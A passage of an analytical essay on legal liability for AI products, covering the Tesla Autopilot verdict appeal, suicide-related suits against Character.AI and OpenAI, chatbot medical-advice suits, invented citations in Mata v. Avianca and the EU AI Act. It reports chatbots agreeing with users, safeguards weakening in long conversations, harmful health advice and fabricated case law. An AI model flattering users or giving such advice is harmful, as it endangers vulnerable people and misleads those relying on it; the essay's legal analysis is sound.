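The Chamber, a business lobby, and its allies argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. The worry is fair, because a claimant can always find some feature that one competitor offers. But since 2017 General Motors had sold a system that worked only on mapped highways and tracked the driver's eyes, so alternatives existed, even if they were rare. If rarity alone were a defense, carmakers could avoid liability by all being slow to improve.

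The Washington Legal Foundation, a business-friendly legal group, argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that the $200 million award has no legal basis because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. That doesn't quite follow, because punitive damages depend on how badly the maker behaved, and a driver's larger share of the fault for one crash doesn't measure that. The foundation's claim that Tesla did nothing reprehensible is a better argument, and it depends on what the company knew about how people used Autopilot.

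The attorneys general of Florida, Georgia and Alabama want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net compensatory damages". If that phrase means Tesla's $43 million share, the limit would be about $129 million, saving Tesla about $70 million. If the court instead counted the full $129 million in compensatory damages, the limit would be $387 million and would not reduce the punitive damages. McGee's carelessness has already cut Tesla's compensatory damages by two thirds, and on the states' reading it would cut the punitive damages too.

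Tesla settled at least four other cases between the verdict and February, according to Electrek (2026), and dozens more were still in the courts. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports another settlement in September. The judge in that case had called the name "Autopilot" misleading and let the claim of fraudulent misrepresentation proceed, according to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026). The settlement's terms are confidential, so it doesn't show how a jury would have divided the fault.

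A driver's deliberate or mistaken action can still account for a crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the National Transportation Safety Board found a Texas driver had fully pressed the accelerator before the car hit a family's home. The board investigates causes and doesn't assign liability. McGee had also overridden the speed control, and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible, so an override doesn't by itself settle who is liable.

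Courts also need access to such records. Electrek reports that in October 2025 the trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims' lawyers did not exist. A hospital that relies on a maker's logs to learn how its doctors use an alert might ask for its own copy.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Tesla could not deny that a car is a product, but chatbot companies argued that their software was not one, because product law would let an injured person sue over a defect without proving carelessness. The first important ruling came in Garcia v. Character Technologies. A Florida mother brought the suit after her 14-year-old son died by suicide, following months of using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to invented characters. The company argued that the app was a service and that the characters'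 words were protected speech.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

This distinction suits a tool that people use in many ways. Conversations vary, but the maker provides the age check, the reporting tools and the safeguards, so a court that focuses on them can judge the design without first deciding how people ought to talk to a chatbot. The distinction may be hard to maintain, though, because a model's tendency to agree with its user is a feature of the app that appears only in what the model writes.

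One trial judge issued the ruling before hearing any evidence. Character Technologies and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

Other courts have since ruled similarly. Section 230, a US law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, and social media companies have long relied on it. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defense for chatbots. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) explains that the law doesn't cover what the platform itself creates, and a chatbot's replies are not another user's posts.

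### "Misuse" in Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their son, who was 16, had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer to the suit that November. To the extent that anything could be called the cause, the company blamed, among other things, "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. Its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm or evading its safeguards. OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that his difficulties had begun long before he used it.

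OpenAI's argument about its terms of use is the weaker one. Few people read such terms, and OpenAI will struggle to call conversations like Raine's unforeseeable. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the figure doesn't show that the design was defective, because people in distress would also turn to a well-designed chatbot.

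The 100 referrals are a better defense, because they suggest that the safeguards worked at least some of the time and make it harder to prove that a different design would have prevented the death. But on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken in long ones. A person who asks ChatGPT one question therefore gets better protection than someone who talks to it for hours, and people in serious trouble may well be among those who talk longest. Here the difference in use changed how the product behaved, and only the maker could correct that.

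OpenAI can also fairly argue that it can't design a chatbot for hundreds of millions of people around only its most vulnerable users. If ChatGPT ended every conversation that mentioned self-harm, it would turn away nurses asking about overdoses, novelists, and people who are helped by talking. The parents would have to describe a change that protects people like their son without turning away too many of these other users.

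Since January 2026, a California statute has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that others were at fault, so the misuse defense remains available. California's rule against using later repairs as evidence doesn't apply to strict product liability claims, so a jury could hear about the parental controls that OpenAI introduced after the suit.

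### More suits against OpenAI

Stan counted more than 20 pending suits against OpenAI in June 2026. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that by December there were 33 in San Francisco alone, coordinated before one court. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families, filed three of the suits in October and accuses OpenAI of negligence. Coordination lets a judge handle the questions the cases share, such as how OpenAI tested ChatGPT, but each family still has to prove what happened to its own relative. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reports that as of December 1 the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible.

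On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product and wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Five weeks later, Uthmeier signed the brief asking the appeals court to throw out the verdict against Tesla, arguing in part that excessive punitive damages deter innovation. The two positions are legally compatible, but someone injured by a car might see them as inconsistent.

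Two of the other suits resemble the medical cases in Bean and colleagues' experiment. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that parents say the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off her anti-seizure medication. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a man says that bad advice made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lungs. OpenAI can contest these allegations. If the cases reach a jury, OpenAI could point to the many people who get sound medical advice from ChatGPT, and the plaintiffs could point to chatbots that interview people about their symptoms first, the kind of alternative design that courts look for in product cases.

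VandeHei and Allen point out that AI companies have documented the dangers of their products more openly than any earlier industry, and they expect company lawyers to press for less candor. OpenAI's 0.15% estimate, for example, informed the public but also gave claimants evidence that harm was foreseeable. Lawyers for the companies will say that this openness shows how seriously the companies took the risks. A maker that stopped measuring how people use its product could still be held liable, because courts generally also hold makers responsible for what they should have known.

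### When the user or the deployer answers

Courts have had less sympathy for professionals who fail to check an AI's work. In Mata v. Avianca, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers submitted a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using the tool but fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, because lawyers must make sure that their filings are accurate. Some lawyers check their citations and others don't, and judges have held the lawyers responsible for this difference. The rule is easy to defend because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes and, unlike a teenager at home, has the training and a professional duty to do so.

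A Canadian tribunal ruled in 2024 that Air Canada couldn't expect customers to check its chatbot's answers. In 2022, the chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although another page on the site said the opposite. The airline argued that he could have found the right page. The tribunal reasoned that a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is more reliable than another. It held the airline responsible for the error, even though some customers would have checked the answer and others wouldn't. The claim didn't involve the chatbot's maker.

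### Who must do what under the EU AI Act

Courts assign responsibility after something has gone wrong, whereas the European Union's 2024 AI Act divides it in advance between "providers", who develop a system and market it under their own name, and "deployers", who use it in their work. Most of the Act's duties concern high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, software for triaging emergency patients, and tools that help judges reach decisions.

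Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, a maker must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively in its intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 13 requires instructions that cover matters including the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 9 ranks remedies much as the FDA does, with design first and information and training last.

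Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital must make sure its staff follow the system's instructions, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, report serious risks to the maker, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

In the hypothetical ward, the maker would have to show that a doctor can effectively oversee an alert that is wrong eleven times out of twelve. The hospital would have to notice that the senior doctor closes every pop-up and act on it. Neither could avoid its own duty simply by blaming the other.

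Makers could still try to shift the burden, because Article 14 lets them leave some oversight measures to the deployer. Suppose the sepsis alert's manual required a doctor to examine every flagged patient within ten minutes. A short-staffed hospital would breach its duties almost at once, while the maker would look careful. Article 9 is the best protection against this because it requires makers to address risks through design before relying on instructions. A regulator would have to enforce that order by asking which better designs the maker had tried.

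Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, an organization that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that told its staff to triage emergency patients with a general-purpose chatbot could take on those duties, even though it had written no software. The rule discourages hospitals from officially adopting unplanned uses, but it may also tempt managers not to ask how their nurses use the chatbot.

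The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them. They now apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as triage software, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that other safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that companies could not comply before the technical standards were ready.

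The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied to makers and deployers since February 2, 2025, and isn't limited to high-risk systems. The original text required them to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The amended version requires only measures that support the development of AI literacy. The softer wording is easier to defend on the evidence, since the trials of training had mixed results and no employer can guarantee what its staff will learn. Until the postponed rules take effect, however, the AI Act will require a hospital to help its doctors understand the sepsis alert without requiring the maker to build an alert that they can effectively oversee. European medical-device law already requires the maker to reduce use errors as far as possible, so the hospital's complaint about the pop-up would have to rely on that law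 in the meantime.
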